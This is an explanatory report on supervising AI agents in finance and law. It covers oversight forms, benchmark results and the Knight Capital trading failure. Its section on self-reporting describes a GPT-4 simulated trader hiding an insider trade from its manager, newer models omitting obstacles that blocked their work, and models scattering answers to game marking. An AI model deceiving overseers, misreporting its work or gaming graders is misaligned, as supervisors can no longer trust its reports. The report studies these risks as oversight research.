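# Human oversight of AI agents that carry out consequential work in finance and law

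## What AI agents do in finance and law, and what supervising them means

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out multi-step tasks using tools such as databases, email or payment systems. Banks, brokers, insurers and law firms first used generative AI mainly to summarise and draft, and a person read the result before anyone acted on it. Agents can also close a fraud alert, propose a payment, or take a legal document from research to finished draft. Human oversight means the arrangements by which people approve, monitor, stop or correct that work. How much oversight an agent needs depends on what it does and what happens if it goes wrong.

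### Agents, chatbots and fixed rules

*Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) defines agentic AI as systems that perform complex and extended tasks autonomously, often with limited human oversight. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, published this text as a consultation draft in June 2026, with a final version in October.

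One of its case studies shows the difference between an agent and older tools. A large international bank built an agent to catch new kinds of fraud. The agent runs continuously, picks out suspicious patterns, assesses how severe they are, and writes a detection rule for each. The bank's fraud analysts approve every new rule before it goes live. Each rule is ordinary automation that flags whatever matches its conditions, in the same way every time. The agent gets from the data to a finished rule without anyone prompting each step, whereas a chatbot would answer an analyst's question about a pattern and then wait for the next question. The agent has helped write or update three quarters of the bank's card fraud rules, and fraud losses fell by more than 20% in the first half of the 2026 financial year compared with a year earlier. The bank was also running other AI monitoring, so it is hard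 to say how much of that fall was due to the agent.

The Thomson Reuters Institute's *2026 AI in Professional Services Report* (2026) gives the example of a law office system that researches the law, drafts a document, looks for pitfalls and revises the draft without step-by-step guidance. A lawyer using a chatbot reads each answer to write the next prompt, so some review happens in the course of using it. An agent needs human input only at points fixed in advance, as Warren explains in *Agentic AI following GenAI’s growth trajectory in legal*. Someone therefore has to choose those points.

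### How many firms use them

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, in *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), surveyed 352 financial firms between October 2025 and January 2026. Of these, 52% reported active adoption of agentic AI, a figure that combines the 29% that were only piloting agents with the 23% that had reached the later stages, which the Centre calls scaling and transforming. Adoption was higher among financial-technology firms (57%), which made up 203 of the 352, than among traditional institutions (45%). The firms volunteered for the survey and reported their own adoption. The sample leans towards smaller firms, and those keen on AI were probably more likely to respond. The overall figure is probably too high for the whole industry at that date, though the true share may well have reached 52% a year later.

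Law firms reported less use of agents than finance firms did. The Thomson Reuters Institute surveyed 1,514 professionals in law, tax, corporate risk and government across 27 countries in October and November 2025. Of these, 15% said their organisation used agentic AI, and another 53% said it was planning or considering it. Among the legal respondents, Warren puts current use at under 20%, with about half planning or considering it. The Cambridge figure for finance includes pilots, so its 23% is the closer comparison, and the gap between finance and law is narrower than the headline numbers suggest. Some of the Institute's respondents also confused agents with generative AI in general, which makes the small percentages less reliable.

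LexisNexis reported in *Lawyer preference for AI grounded in legal sources rises to 81%* (2026) that 94% of 543 UK legal professionals surveyed used AI for legal work. That figure covers AI of any kind, and a lawyer can use AI every day without ever using an agent.

LawNext's *Thomson Reuters Future of Professionals Report Warns of Widening Gap* (2026) reports that 34% of the 1,816 professionals Thomson Reuters surveyed in March and April 2026 used AI tools that their organisation had not sanctioned, in ways it could not see. This is a problem for supervisors because a firm cannot put a checkpoint in a tool it does not know about.

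### What makes a task consequential

A task is consequential if its result changes someone's money, legal position or rights, or is hard to undo. For example, an agent that sends the other side an acceptance of a contract may have bound the client, while one that only summarises the contract for a colleague has changed nothing yet.

Value at stake is the easiest part to measure, but it is also the easiest to get wrong. A £15 error in one customer's fee is trivial, but an agent that repeats it across 200,000 accounts makes a £3 million error, so the relevant sum is the total across every case the agent handles. The effect on a person can be large even when the sum is modest, as when an insurer refuses a claim for medical treatment. Legal effect often depends on a single act. A draft court document, for example, has no legal effect until it is filed.

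Reversibility deserves the most weight with agents because they work fast and in long chains of steps. The Financial Stability Board warns that one task may involve hundreds of smaller steps, that a mistake can happen at each, and that staff may find the results hard or impossible to reverse. In one example in its draft, a firm piloting an agent on operational tasks bars it from all financial transactions until further testing.

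Some consequential tasks seem minor. Closing a fraud alert moves no money and sends no letter, but if the alert was correct, the fraud continues and nobody has a reason to look again.

Professionals seem to agree roughly on which tasks AI should be trusted with. In a 2024 survey by the Thomson Reuters Institute, more than 95% thought it ethical to trust AI with basic administrative tasks, but fewer than 10% were comfortable with AI representing clients in court or making final decisions on complex matters.

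### The forms of oversight

The Board's June draft contains the most complete short list of ways to keep people in control. The examples in the table come from the Board.

| Form | What people do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | Approve every decision before it takes effect | Approval of a health insurance claim |
| Human on the loop | Let the system act, and step in periodically or when needed | A chatbot handles routine enquiries and alerts staff when a customer seems frustrated |
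| AI in the loop | Use AI to help with monitoring, while keeping control | Staff respond to automated alerts |
| Human in command | Decide how much autonomy the system gets and set its limits | Highly autonomous systems, such as agents |
| Kill switch | Halt the system, or cut it back in stages | Disabling algorithmic trading |
| Contestability | Appeal against a result and seek redress | A customer challenges a refused loan |

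These forms of oversight operate at different times, and a firm can combine them. People in command set limits before the agent starts, reviewers approve or monitor while it works, and the customer appeals afterwards. A kill switch prevents further damage but does not reverse a payment already made. An appeal helps only a customer who knows there was a decision to contest, and the Board notes that poor disclosure of AI use can leave customers unable to challenge it.

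The Board describes the bank's fraud detection as having a human in the loop because analysts approve every new rule. Once a rule is live, however, it runs automatically on the millions of payments the bank processes each day, and nobody approves the individual flags. "Human in the loop" is therefore an incomplete description unless the reader knows whether the human approves each rule or each use of it.

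Approving everything also takes time. A large insurer in the Board's draft receives about 4,000 requests a month for preliminary underwriting assessments. AI now drafts each assessment in about 45 seconds, down from one to three business days, and the underwriting team reviews the draft. Suppose a careful review takes ten minutes. The team would then need about 670 hours a month, or the working time of roughly four people. A one-minute glance at each draft would take only 67 hours. As AI gets faster, human review takes up a larger share of the total time, and the temptation to cut it short grows.

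That is why few people propose requiring approval for every step an agent takes. The Board ties the intensity of oversight to how material and risky a use is, and to how autonomous, complex and explainable the system is. The final text keeps that link, as InfoCom reported in *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026). It adds that firms should set clear triggers for when an agent must seek approval, according to Channel NewsAsia's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*.

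### Makers, checkers and automation bias

Banks used maker-checker control long before they had AI. One person enters a transaction, such as a payment, and a different person must approve it. A mistake gets through only if both miss it, and a theft only if both take part or one is careless. The Financial Stability Board suggests a similar approach for AI agents, with human approval or "dual authorisation" for transactions above a certain value, limits on agents' direct access to payment systems, and an audit trail of what they do.

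The natural arrangement is for the agent to act as maker and a person as checker, but errors can still go unnoticed. If the employee who wrote the agent's instructions also approves its output, a misunderstanding in the instructions passes both stages. If the checker is instead a second agent built on the same underlying model, the two may be prone to the same errors.

The arithmetic is simple. Let p be the share of an agent's proposals that are wrong, and m the share of those errors that the checker misses. The share of all proposals that go through wrong is then

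p × m

If 2% of an agent's proposals are wrong (p) and the reviewer misses 10% of those (m), two wrong proposals in every thousand are approved. If the reviewer misses 80%, sixteen in every thousand are approved, and the sign-off removes only a fifth of the errors.

Automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, increases m. The Board lists beliefs that weaken oversight, including that AI output is nearly always correct and that human involvement ensures effective oversight. The extreme case is rubber-stamping, where a reviewer approves nearly everything without real review. This is hard to spot from the approval rate. If an agent is right 98% of the time, a perfect reviewer approves 98% of its proposals, but so does a reviewer who rejects one in fifty at random without reading any. To tell the two reviewers apart, the firm has to independently recheck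 a sample of cases.

The Board therefore recommends that reviewers have the ability, authority and incentive to intervene. It also says firms should reward the quality of review, track when people override the system, and investigate staff who consistently approve an agent's recommendations unchanged. These steps are sensible, but the Board offers no measurements of how well they work. An experiment on loan reviewers, discussed under loan decisions, gives some evidence on how reviewers behave.

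### Who approves, who answers and who pays

In both finance and law, a firm or lawyer may delegate work but stays responsible for it. The Board writes that financial institutions and individuals "retain ultimate accountability" even where machines do most of the monitoring. The Board's practices are not binding, so in finance this rule gets its legal force from national law and regulation. For lawyers it comes from professional duties, and Warren concludes that lawyer oversight will be a necessary part of any agentic system. An American chief legal officer told the Thomson Reuters Institute that people should check AI's work the way a senior lawyer checks a junior associate's.

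Supervising an agent is only partly like supervising a junior. In June the Board suggested that firms adapt their personnel controls to treat agents as "synthetic employees". By October it had dropped the idea, and it now tells firms that agents do not reason like humans and may interpret goals in unexpected ways. An agent's actions and capabilities can also change when it gains new tools or receives new prompts, according to the final text quoted by PYMNTS in *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026). A partner who has worked with a trainee for a year knows roughly what the trainee gets wrong, but similar experience with an agent is less useful if the agent has just gained a new tool.

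Responsibility also covers three questions that are better kept separate. Suppose a company's agent proposes paying a forged invoice for £40,000, and a clerk clicks "approve".

- Who must approve? The clerk, under the company's payment limits.
- Who is accountable? Perhaps the manager in charge of payments, who has to explain to the board or a regulator why one click was enough.
- Who pays for the loss? The company, its bank, the software supplier or an insurer, depending on the contracts and the law of payments.

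The clerk may have followed the procedure exactly, the manager may still have to answer for the procedure, and neither may owe a penny.

Regulators, financial firms and AI vendors disagree about who should be accountable. In the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance survey, 38% of regulators placed primary responsibility on the regulated financial institution, compared with 18% of financial firms and 16% of AI vendors. Firms and vendors more often wanted to decide case by case (35% and 39%), and they were more open than regulators to sharing accountability. Some of this difference is surely self-interest. Some may come from how respondents understood "accountability", since a bank can accept that it answers to its supervisor for an agent's mistake and still expect the vendor whose model failed to share the cost.

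## How well agents do accounting, banking and legal work in tests

How much a reviewer has to catch depends on how often the agent is wrong. The closest measurements come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a marking scheme that different agents can attempt. The error rates are far above 2%. In late 2026 the best agents left something wrong or missing in between about a quarter and all of the tasks, depending on how long the tasks were and how strictly the testers marked them.

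### The tests and their scores

Mercor, a company that sells expert-written tasks and data to AI developers, runs APEX-Agents, a test of how well AI agents do the work of investment banking analysts, management consultants and corporate lawyers. According to Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents*, people from those professions spent five to ten days building each "world", a fictional project with its own files, then wrote tasks and yes-or-no criteria for marking the answers. One sample task, in Mercor's *Best AI models for corporate lawyer agents*, concerns an accident at sea. The agent must use a summary of claims, the law and a survey of the ship to calculate the most that each of two companies could owe under the US Oil Pollution Act. It passes only if both figures are exact and its memo concludes that the maximums are equal.

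*APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) reported in January that the best agent got 24.0% of tasks fully right at the first attempt. By September the best score was 68.6%, according to *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1* (Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues, 2026). Some of that rise comes from clearer tasks, since the September version replaced the original 480 tasks with 240 revised ones.

Mercor built a second test, *APEX-Accounting*, with the financial software company Ramp (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026). It uses ten fictional companies, each shown at the end of a month, when accountants "close the books" by checking that records agree, entering missing items and settling the final figures. The agent gets a short request and must find the seven or eight relevant files itself and deal with contradictions that the experts planted. In July the best model met 56.4% of the criteria.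 Mercor has since cut the test from 160 tasks to 100, so later scores are not strictly comparable.

The testing company Vals AI tests agents on financial analysis and legal research. Its finance questions concern American companies' public filings and resemble a junior analyst's work. Vals AI's *Finance Agent v2* (2026) explains that an answer that fails a "dealbreaker" criterion gets no credit, however good the rest is. In June the best model scored 57.9% with partial credit, and no model got more than about 46% of questions entirely right. On financial modelling and on comparing past deals, the top score was only 23%.

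*Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 413 legal questions from practising US lawyers, who spent about four hours on each. An answer counts as correct only if it meets every criterion and every link it cites leads to the authority claimed. The best of 13 models, all from the first half of 2026, answered 42.9% correctly.

Harvey, which makes AI software for law firms, built a test of whole assignments, such as reviewing a commercial lease or preparing questions for a witness. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs a 120-assignment version called LAB-AA. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* requires the work on each assignment to meet every criterion, and one material hallucination (an important claim that the source documents do not support) reduces the score for that assignment to zero.

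The τ³-Banking test gives agents 97 customer-support tasks and about 700 policy documents to follow, and the testers check what happened to the account or the dispute. In November the research firm SemiAnalysis released GDPx, a test that allows eight hours per task by default. Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* describes its finance example, in which a fund buys about 62% of a snack company for $880 million and the agent has to find the facts in about 2,000 files.

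The table gives leading scores from late 2026. They come from Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, Vals AI's *Finance Agent Leaderboard and Methodology*, OpenAI's *Astra for Law leads in legal intelligence* and, for GDPx, Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*.

| Test | Leading score | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| APEX-Agents | 84.2% | Probably the average share of criteria met |
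| APEX-Accounting | 71.5% | Average share of criteria met |
| Finance Agent v2.1 | 69.5% | Partial credit, with zero for a failed dealbreaker |
| τ³-Banking | 59.8% | Correct outcomes in the bank's systems |
| Legal Research Bench | 53.8% | Answers entirely right |
| Harvey assignments (LAB-AA) | 20.8% | Assignments entirely right, with no material hallucination |
| GDPx, legal tasks | 0% | Tasks passed |

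Models released within a few months of each other therefore score anywhere from 84% to zero. A firm that quotes one of these scores to justify lighter supervision should say which test it comes from and how the testers marked it.

Low scores for AI agents do not show that people would do better. In 2025 Vals AI put 200 typical US legal research questions to four AI products and to lawyers, who could use any research tool without generative AI. The lawyers scored 69% and the AI products 74% to 78%, according to Hurlburt (2025) in *Readme*. Many of those questions were simpler than the ones in Legal Research Bench, and most of the harder tests have no human score for comparison.

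The marking is also open to dispute. When lawyers marked the same Legal Research Bench answers, they agreed on only about 83% of the criteria. Vals AI published a sample from its finance test in which the agent had to say whether the health insurer Centene had to pay rebates to policyholders. The agent answered yes for some state plans and no for the company as a whole. The marking scheme required a plain no, so the answer lost points, although an analyst could reasonably prefer it.

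### Which errors a reviewer would notice

An agent that meets 71.5% of the criteria might do seven in ten tasks perfectly and the rest badly, or it might miss something in almost every task. Accounting results are closer to the second case. Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting* describes the share of tasks that the best models fully complete at the first attempt as "small". The difference between criteria met and tasks fully completed is smaller in corporate law, where OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra met 88.9% of the criteria and got 73.4% of tasks fully right. Investment banking was harder than corporate law, with a top score of 77.1% of criteria in September, according to Mercor's *Best AI models for investment banking analyst agents*.

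AI models' legal answers often leave out something important. On Legal Research Bench, Claude Opus 4.8 earned 85.4% of the available credit but got only 42.9% of answers entirely right. Drozdov and colleagues found that 29.5% of answers across all the models missed at least one criterion of the highest weight, such as the central legal conclusion. Many of the other failed answers lacked a particular statute or controlling authority. In a further 4.3% of runs, the legal answer was complete but a cited link was invalid or led to the wrong place.

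Hallucinations now cause only a small share of at least one system's failures. Astra for Law, a version of GPT-6.2 Astra with its own legal search index, averaged 0.03 material hallucinations per assignment on LAB-AA, or about four across all 120 assignments. It fell short of full credit on roughly 95 of them, so nearly all of those failures must have had another cause, such as a missing point or a wrong conclusion. Hallucinations remain a problem for other developers' models. The best of these on this measure, Claude Opus 5.5, averaged 0.59 per assignment.

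A lawyer can look up a citation to see whether it exists, though some have filed court papers without doing so. An omission is harder to catch because nothing in the document points to it. In a tax example from Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a client who had moved out of her condo in August 2024 asked whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. The agent correctly answered that either date would satisfy the residence requirement for a tax break on up to $250,000 of gains, but it did not mention that she would stop meeting the requirement around the end of August 2027. A reviewer who checked every sentence would have found no mistake, yet the client could have lost the tax break if the sale had been delayed past then.

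In a sample from APEX-Accounting, an agent had to check how a law firm had recorded costs it paid on clients' behalf. The agent reported that the ledger and the general accounts matched, since both showed zero, and flagged $2,950 of mislabelled items. It missed $23,500 of fees that the firm had wrongly recorded as an expense instead of an asset. These fees were missing from both balances, so a reviewer who checked only that the balances matched would have approved the work.

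As agents improve, errors like these may make up a larger share of those that remain. Artificial Analysis also runs AA-Briefcase, a test based on multi-week office projects, in which weaker models missed files or produced unusable results. Stronger models met the obvious requirements but missed details that required combining several sources, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*. The best model in that June comparison, Claude Fable 5, met every criterion on only 3% of tasks.

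A more accurate agent therefore may not make a firm safer. If a new model cuts the error rate from 20% to 10%, but the remaining errors are subtler and the reviewer misses 60% of them instead of 30%, 6% of the work still goes through wrong. These benchmarks measure only the agent's error rate, not the share of errors the reviewer misses.

### How errors compound over many steps

Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and a task has 50 steps. If errors are independent, meaning that a mistake at one step makes a mistake at another no more or less likely, the chance of a task free of error is

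0.99^50 ≈ 0.61

About 39% of tasks would then contain at least one mistake, even though the agent is almost always right at any single step. At 99.9% accuracy per step, about 5% would.

Real errors are not independent, because one misunderstanding can spoil many steps and later steps use the results of earlier ones. A different agent might misread its instructions in one task out of a hundred, get all 50 steps of that task wrong, and make no other mistakes. It would also have 99% accuracy per step, but it would complete 99% of its tasks without error. A supervisor could catch most of this agent's errors by checking how it had understood the instructions before it started, but that check would catch almost no errors if they were scattered.

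The results on Harvey's legal assignments show this clustering. *Parthenon Law* (2026) reports results for 1,251 of them, with a median of 57 criteria each, and its best setups met about 90% of the criteria. If failures were independent, an assignment with 57 criteria would pass in full only 0.25% of the time (0.9^57), but almost 12% of assignments passed. Some of the difference arises because assignments vary in length and difficulty. Still, the failures clearly bunch together, and the flawed assignments tend to have several faults each.

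Failures also recur when an agent repeats the same task. GPT-6 Astra solved 56.3% of the APEX-Agents tasks on all four of its attempts. No model solved more than 68.6% on a single attempt, so if failures fell at random across tasks, the agent would have solved at most about 22% on all four (0.686^4). It evidently solves some tasks every time and repeatedly has trouble with others. Running an agent twice and comparing the answers will catch mistakes that vary between runs, but not ones the agent repeats.

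Agents' results look less consistent in accounting. In July, one model solved 21.5% of the APEX-Accounting tasks at least once in eight attempts, but no model solved more than 2.6% of them in all eight. One good result on a month-end task is therefore weak evidence that the agent will do the same task properly next month.

Bookkeeping errors also carry forward, because one month's closing balance is the next month's opening balance. A mistake left in November makes December's figures wrong even if the agent handles December perfectly. Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* describes AccountingBench, a 2025 test of this by the research company Penrose. Models closed a real company's books month after month, using a year of its records, and their errors built up. APEX-Accounting tests much newer models, but it shows each company at only one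 month-end, so it does not measure how errors pass from one month to the next.

Benchek and colleagues classified 74 poor attempts by the three best models. Faulty reasoning was the main cause of failure for all three, and no attempt failed because of trouble using tools. In seven attempts, the agent worked out a correct intermediate result, then dropped or contradicted it later. In another case, Claude Fable 5 treated a programme director's report as written permission from a donor and released $15,000 of restricted money. Checking an agent's early workings would miss many such errors, because the documents and first calculations are often right.

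### Whether agents report their own failures

Review is much easier if an agent reports what it could not do. The best-known early evidence on agents' reporting was discouraging. In *Large Language Models can Strategically Deceive their Users when Put Under Pressure*, Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn (2023) had GPT-4 act as a stock trader at a simulated company. The agent traded on an insider tip, although it knew that management disapproved of insider trading, and consistently hid the real reason for the trade in its reports to its manager. The researchers designed the situation to put the agent under pressure, so the result does not show how often agents would do this in ordinary work, and GPT-4 is several generations old.

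OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) that the two models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than the earlier GPT-6 Astra. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. A bank or law firm could add similar instructions, but would have to test whether they work as well on its own files. Such omissions matter in accounting because a reconciliation done without one of the bank statements may look the same as a complete one.

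Even an honest agent cannot report a mistake it has not noticed. In the law firm example, the agent disclosed that its answer depended on two registers kept outside the system, but not that it had never opened the document that authorised the firm to recover the missing $23,500. Nothing suggests it was hiding this. It had taken the zero balance as proof that no correction was needed.

Mercor found in July that some models expressed uncertainty by giving several answers to questions that had only one correct answer, which Bennett and colleagues call "scattergunning". This raised their scores because the old marking scheme gave credit if any of the answers was right. The new scheme gives such responses zero, and most of the newest models lose no points under it.

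The new rule makes the scores fairer, but it also rewards agents for committing to one answer. A supervisor may prefer to see two figures and a note on the assumption that explains the difference. Mercor argues that professionals normally pick one answer and that its revised tasks always contain enough information to settle it, but a real client file may not contain that information.

### What the tests leave out

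APEX-Accounting excludes tasks that need a person's help partway through. Benchek and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out a skill accountants use constantly, knowing when to ask a question instead of relying on an assumption. This skill also matters most for oversight, because an agent that asks at the right moment involves a person before any harm occurs. Drozdov and colleagues likewise leave the question of when agents should express uncertainty or defer to a human to future work.

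Real clients are mostly absent from these tests too. The facts of a fictional project don't change while the agent works, whereas a client may forget a document or change the instructions halfway through. Opponents are a harder problem, because a fraudster who knew that an agent handled a company's invoices would prepare documents to deceive it. The contradictions planted in APEX-Accounting resemble ordinary clerical mistakes, so a good score on them is weak evidence of how well the agent would handle deliberate deception.

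Some tests have begun to cover firms' own rules. *Recursa* (2026) describes Harvey's Firm Knowledge test, in which agents work inside a fictional law firm with 46 clients, 266 matters and 9,288 files, and need to know the firm's particular practices. The 700 policy documents in τ³-Banking serve a similar purpose. Both tests still use substitutes for a real firm's rules, which are partly unwritten.

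The largest gap in the leaderboards is human review, since they score the agent's work before anyone has corrected it. BankerToolBench, which covers spreadsheets, presentations and memos, comes closer to measuring the effect of review. Around 500 current and former investment bankers took part in the project, according to The Decoder's *500 investment bankers review AI outputs and find none ready*. The bankers judged none of the output ready to send to a client. They thought 13% needed light edits, 41% needed major rework and 27% was unusable. The models dated from early 2026 or before, and newer ones would probably do better. These ratings are the bankers' opinions of how much work remained, and do not measure how many errors they would have missed if they were approving the documents under a deadline.

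## Brokers: the Knight Capital failure and the supervision of trading and advice

Brokers' systems send share orders in fractions of a second, too fast for a person to check each one, whereas a banker can take an hour to correct an agent's memo before the client sees it. Brokers automated these orders long before AI agents existed. The failure at Knight Capital, an American broker, on 1 August 2012 is an unusually well-documented case of such automation going wrong. Knight's software followed fixed rules and did not use AI, but the case shows how little people can do once an automated system is trading. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, investigated and detailed the missing controls.

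### What happened on 1 August 2012

Knight accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes Knight's order router, SMARS, which took each customer order (the "parent") and sent one or more smaller "child" orders to exchanges and other trading venues until it had filled the parent. The New York Stock Exchange was to start a new programme for retail orders on 1 August, and Knight wrote new router code so that its customers could take part.

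Knight intended the new code to replace an old function called Power Peg, which it had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. The new code reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on, which was safe only if Power Peg was gone from every server.

Power Peg also no longer stopped when a parent order was full. It had originally done this by counting the shares traded for each order, but in 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's code and did not test whether Power Peg still worked without it.

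On 27 July 2012, Knight began installing the new code in stages on the router's eight servers, but a technician missed one. Nobody checked the installation, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

The first warnings came at about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August. The router had received some orders for pre-market trading, and an internal system began emailing a group of staff about an error labelled "Power Peg disabled". The system sent 97 emails before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

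When the market opened, seven servers handled the new retail orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg and kept sending child orders for each parent order, no matter how many shares it had already traded. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders had been filled, but that information never reached the router.

Senior staff noticed large positions building up at the open. Knight had no procedure for such an incident, so its technology team searched for the fault while the router went on trading. In one attempted fix, the team removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. Power Peg was also still on those servers, and further customer orders then activated it.

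Knight stopped the orders after about 45 minutes. By then, the router had sent millions of orders while handling 212 small customer orders, and had completed about 4 million trades, covering 397 million shares in 154 stocks. Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and sold short (sold without owning them) about $3.15 billion of others. It lost more than $460 million on these positions. The trading also affected other investors, as the price moved by over 10% in 37 of the stocks where Knight's trades made up more than half the volume.

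Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, less than 3% of what the error cost, without admitting or denying the findings. According to the SEC (2013), this was the first case it had brought under its market access rule.

### Why nobody could have approved the orders

Averaged over the 45 minutes, the loss was

$460 million / 45 ≈ $10.2 million per minute

or about $170,000 a second. The loss did not build up this evenly, since the final figure depended on the prices at which Knight got out of its positions, but the average gives a sense of what a minute's delay cost.

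The router completed nearly 1,500 trades a second. If each approval took only five seconds, Knight would have needed about 7,400 people approving trades at once. Approving the customers' orders instead would not have helped, because each was an ordinary small order that a careful person would have been right to approve, and the fault lay in what the router did afterwards. The pace would have been manageable, since 212 orders in 45 minutes is one every 13 seconds.

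Knight had people monitoring its trading, an arrangement now called a human on the loop. The unwanted trades collected in an account with a $2 million limit. Knight's positions, bought and sold short, reached a total of $6.65 billion, so if they grew at a steady rate, they passed the limit within the first second. Exceeding the limit did not stop the orders because Knight had not connected it to the router. The monitoring screen did not display limits or raise automatic alerts, and it lagged when trading was heavy. Staff had to remember the limit, notice the breach and work out which system was responsible, although the account mixed positions from several sources. They then had to decide, without instructions, whether to disconnect a router that handled about 1% of US share trading. Each five minutes that the unwanted trading continued cost Knight about $51 million on average.

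Human checks would have been useful earlier, when there was time for them. The SEC concluded that double-checking the installation could have caught the missed server and prevented the failure. The emails gave staff another 89 minutes to find the error. These judgements are made in hindsight, and a second technician can be careless too, but comparing the files on eight servers is quick and gives a definite answer. Knight needed both a person's sign-off on the new code and an automatic limit on orders.

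### The market access rule

The SEC had required such limits since 2011 under Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule. It adopted the rule in November 2010 for brokers that can send orders directly to exchanges and other trading venues.

The rule requires controls that act before the broker sends an order. They must be reasonably designed to block orders that would take a customer or the broker past a preset credit or capital limit, and orders whose price, size or repetition suggests a mistake. A screen that shows positions after the trades, as Knight's did, cannot block those orders.

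Knight checked orders mostly before they reached the router, and the SEC found no adequate control on the orders leaving it. Comparing the two would have revealed 212 orders going in and millions coming out. The router capped prices at 9.5% from the best available quote, but the cap did not cover these 212 orders, which had arrived before the market opened.

The controls must also be under the broker's direct and exclusive control, with a narrow exception where another registered broker takes on some of them. When a customer uses its own software to trade through the broker's connection, the broker cannot simply rely on limits that the customer has built in and could switch off.

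Finally, the broker must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule. In March 2012, Knight's chief executive certified only that the firm had "processes" to comply, because of a drafting error that nobody had noticed. The SEC still treated this as a violation, because a firm can have processes without having controls that work.

Better wording in the certificate would not have prevented the Power Peg failure. The chief executive and the eight senior employees who had signed similar statements sincerely believed that the controls complied, but they relied on reviews that never considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Knight had received a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks quoted prices based on leftover test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that system without checking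 whether its other systems could also send bad orders. A certificate makes one person answerable for the controls, which gives that person a reason to question them closely, but it is reliable only if the review behind it is thorough.

### Which of these controls would work on an AI agent

Limits on outgoing orders carry over to AI agents almost unchanged, because they work whatever the reason for the order. A $2 million cap blocks the order that would exceed it, whether the cause is forgotten code or an agent that misread a client's email. The same goes for checks on duplicate orders and for comparing what goes into a system with what comes out. Had Knight's $2 million limit stopped the router, and had the loss been the same proportion of the position, it would have come to about $140,000. (The account held other positions too, so a workable limit might have had to be higher.)

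The automatic halt is another control that carries over to AI agents. WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* includes, among the controls the case calls for, one that stops a system when it behaves aberrantly. Knight already had a similar control elsewhere in the firm, which automatically shut down certain trading strategies when they breached their profit-and-loss limits.

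The limit should be in a separate system that the agent has no permission to alter, so that it does not depend on the agent's understanding. Power Peg's counter was part of the software it was supposed to restrain, and an unrelated change disabled it. An instruction in an agent's prompt to stay below $2 million has the same weakness, since the agent may misinterpret it or lose track of it in a long task. A broker that rents its agent from a software company should also keep the limits in its own systems, as the requirement of exclusive control implies.

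Power Peg also did damage because Knight had not removed it, so it could still be switched on. The equivalent for an agent is a tool or permission it no longer needs. If a broker tries out a research agent with a connection to the order system and then decides against letting it trade, someone has to remove the connection rather than just tell the agent not to use it.

Other controls rely on software staying the same between changes and giving the same result each time. A test of Power Peg in 2005 could have revealed the missing counter, and repeating the test would have given the same result. Agents are less consistent, as their repeated attempts at the accounting benchmark showed, so a broker has to run a test many times to estimate how often an agent fails.

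The double-check on installation is also weaker for agents. It would catch a missing file or the wrong model version. But an agent's behavior can also change because of a new prompt or a document it reads while working, and reading a document involves no installation to check.

Yearly certification only partly suits AI agents. A chief executive can reasonably certify a set of limits that stay fixed until someone changes them. Certifying how an agent behaves is much harder, because an agent tested in March may have a new model and new tools by August. Knight had a milder version of this problem, since its new code went in four months after the certificate. The rule requires a review at least once a year, so a broker can also review its agents after every significant change without a new rule.

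Even good limits miss trades that are wrong but not large. In the experiment with GPT-4, the simulated trader could have bought shares on an insider tip without exceeding any reasonable cap. An agent could also stay within such a cap while moving $50,000 of a retired customer's savings into a speculative fund. The market access rule does require controls for legal compliance, and software can carry out some of them. For example, it can check whether a firm has arranged to borrow shares before selling them short, which Knight had not done for many of its runaway orders. But whether a trade suits a customer depends on facts about the customer that do not appear in the order.

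### How FINRA's supervision rule applies to agents

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is the self-regulatory body for American brokers, and the SEC approves its rules. FINRA's Rule 3110 requires each firm to have a reasonably designed supervisory system tailored to its business, but largely lets the firm decide how to supervise. FINRA intends its rules to be neutral about technology, so a firm has to supervise an order or a recommendation whether it comes from an employee or an AI agent.

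In December 2025 FINRA added a chapter called *GenAI* to its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), with a part on AI agents. The risks it lists include agents that act without a person's validation and approval, agents that exceed the authority their user has or meant to give, and chains of reasoning too complicated to trace or audit. FINRA also warns about agents that misuse sensitive data, lack specialist knowledge, or pursue badly designed goals at investors' expense.

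Knight's router had the first two problems without any AI. Nobody approved its child orders, and it traded far beyond what the customers had asked for. An agent could be harder to audit than the router was. Investigators traced Knight's loss to one server and a counter moved seven years earlier, but an agent's trade may have no such identifiable fault behind it. The agent's own explanation may also be wrong, as it was in the insider-trading experiment.

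FINRA's advice on these risks is sensible but tentative. It says firms "may wish to consider" whether agents raise new supervisory questions, including how to monitor what an agent can access, where to put a human in the loop, and how to track and restrict the agent's actions. For generative AI in general, FINRA also suggests logging prompts and outputs and recording which model version was in use and when, which are the least a firm would need to investigate a bad trade.

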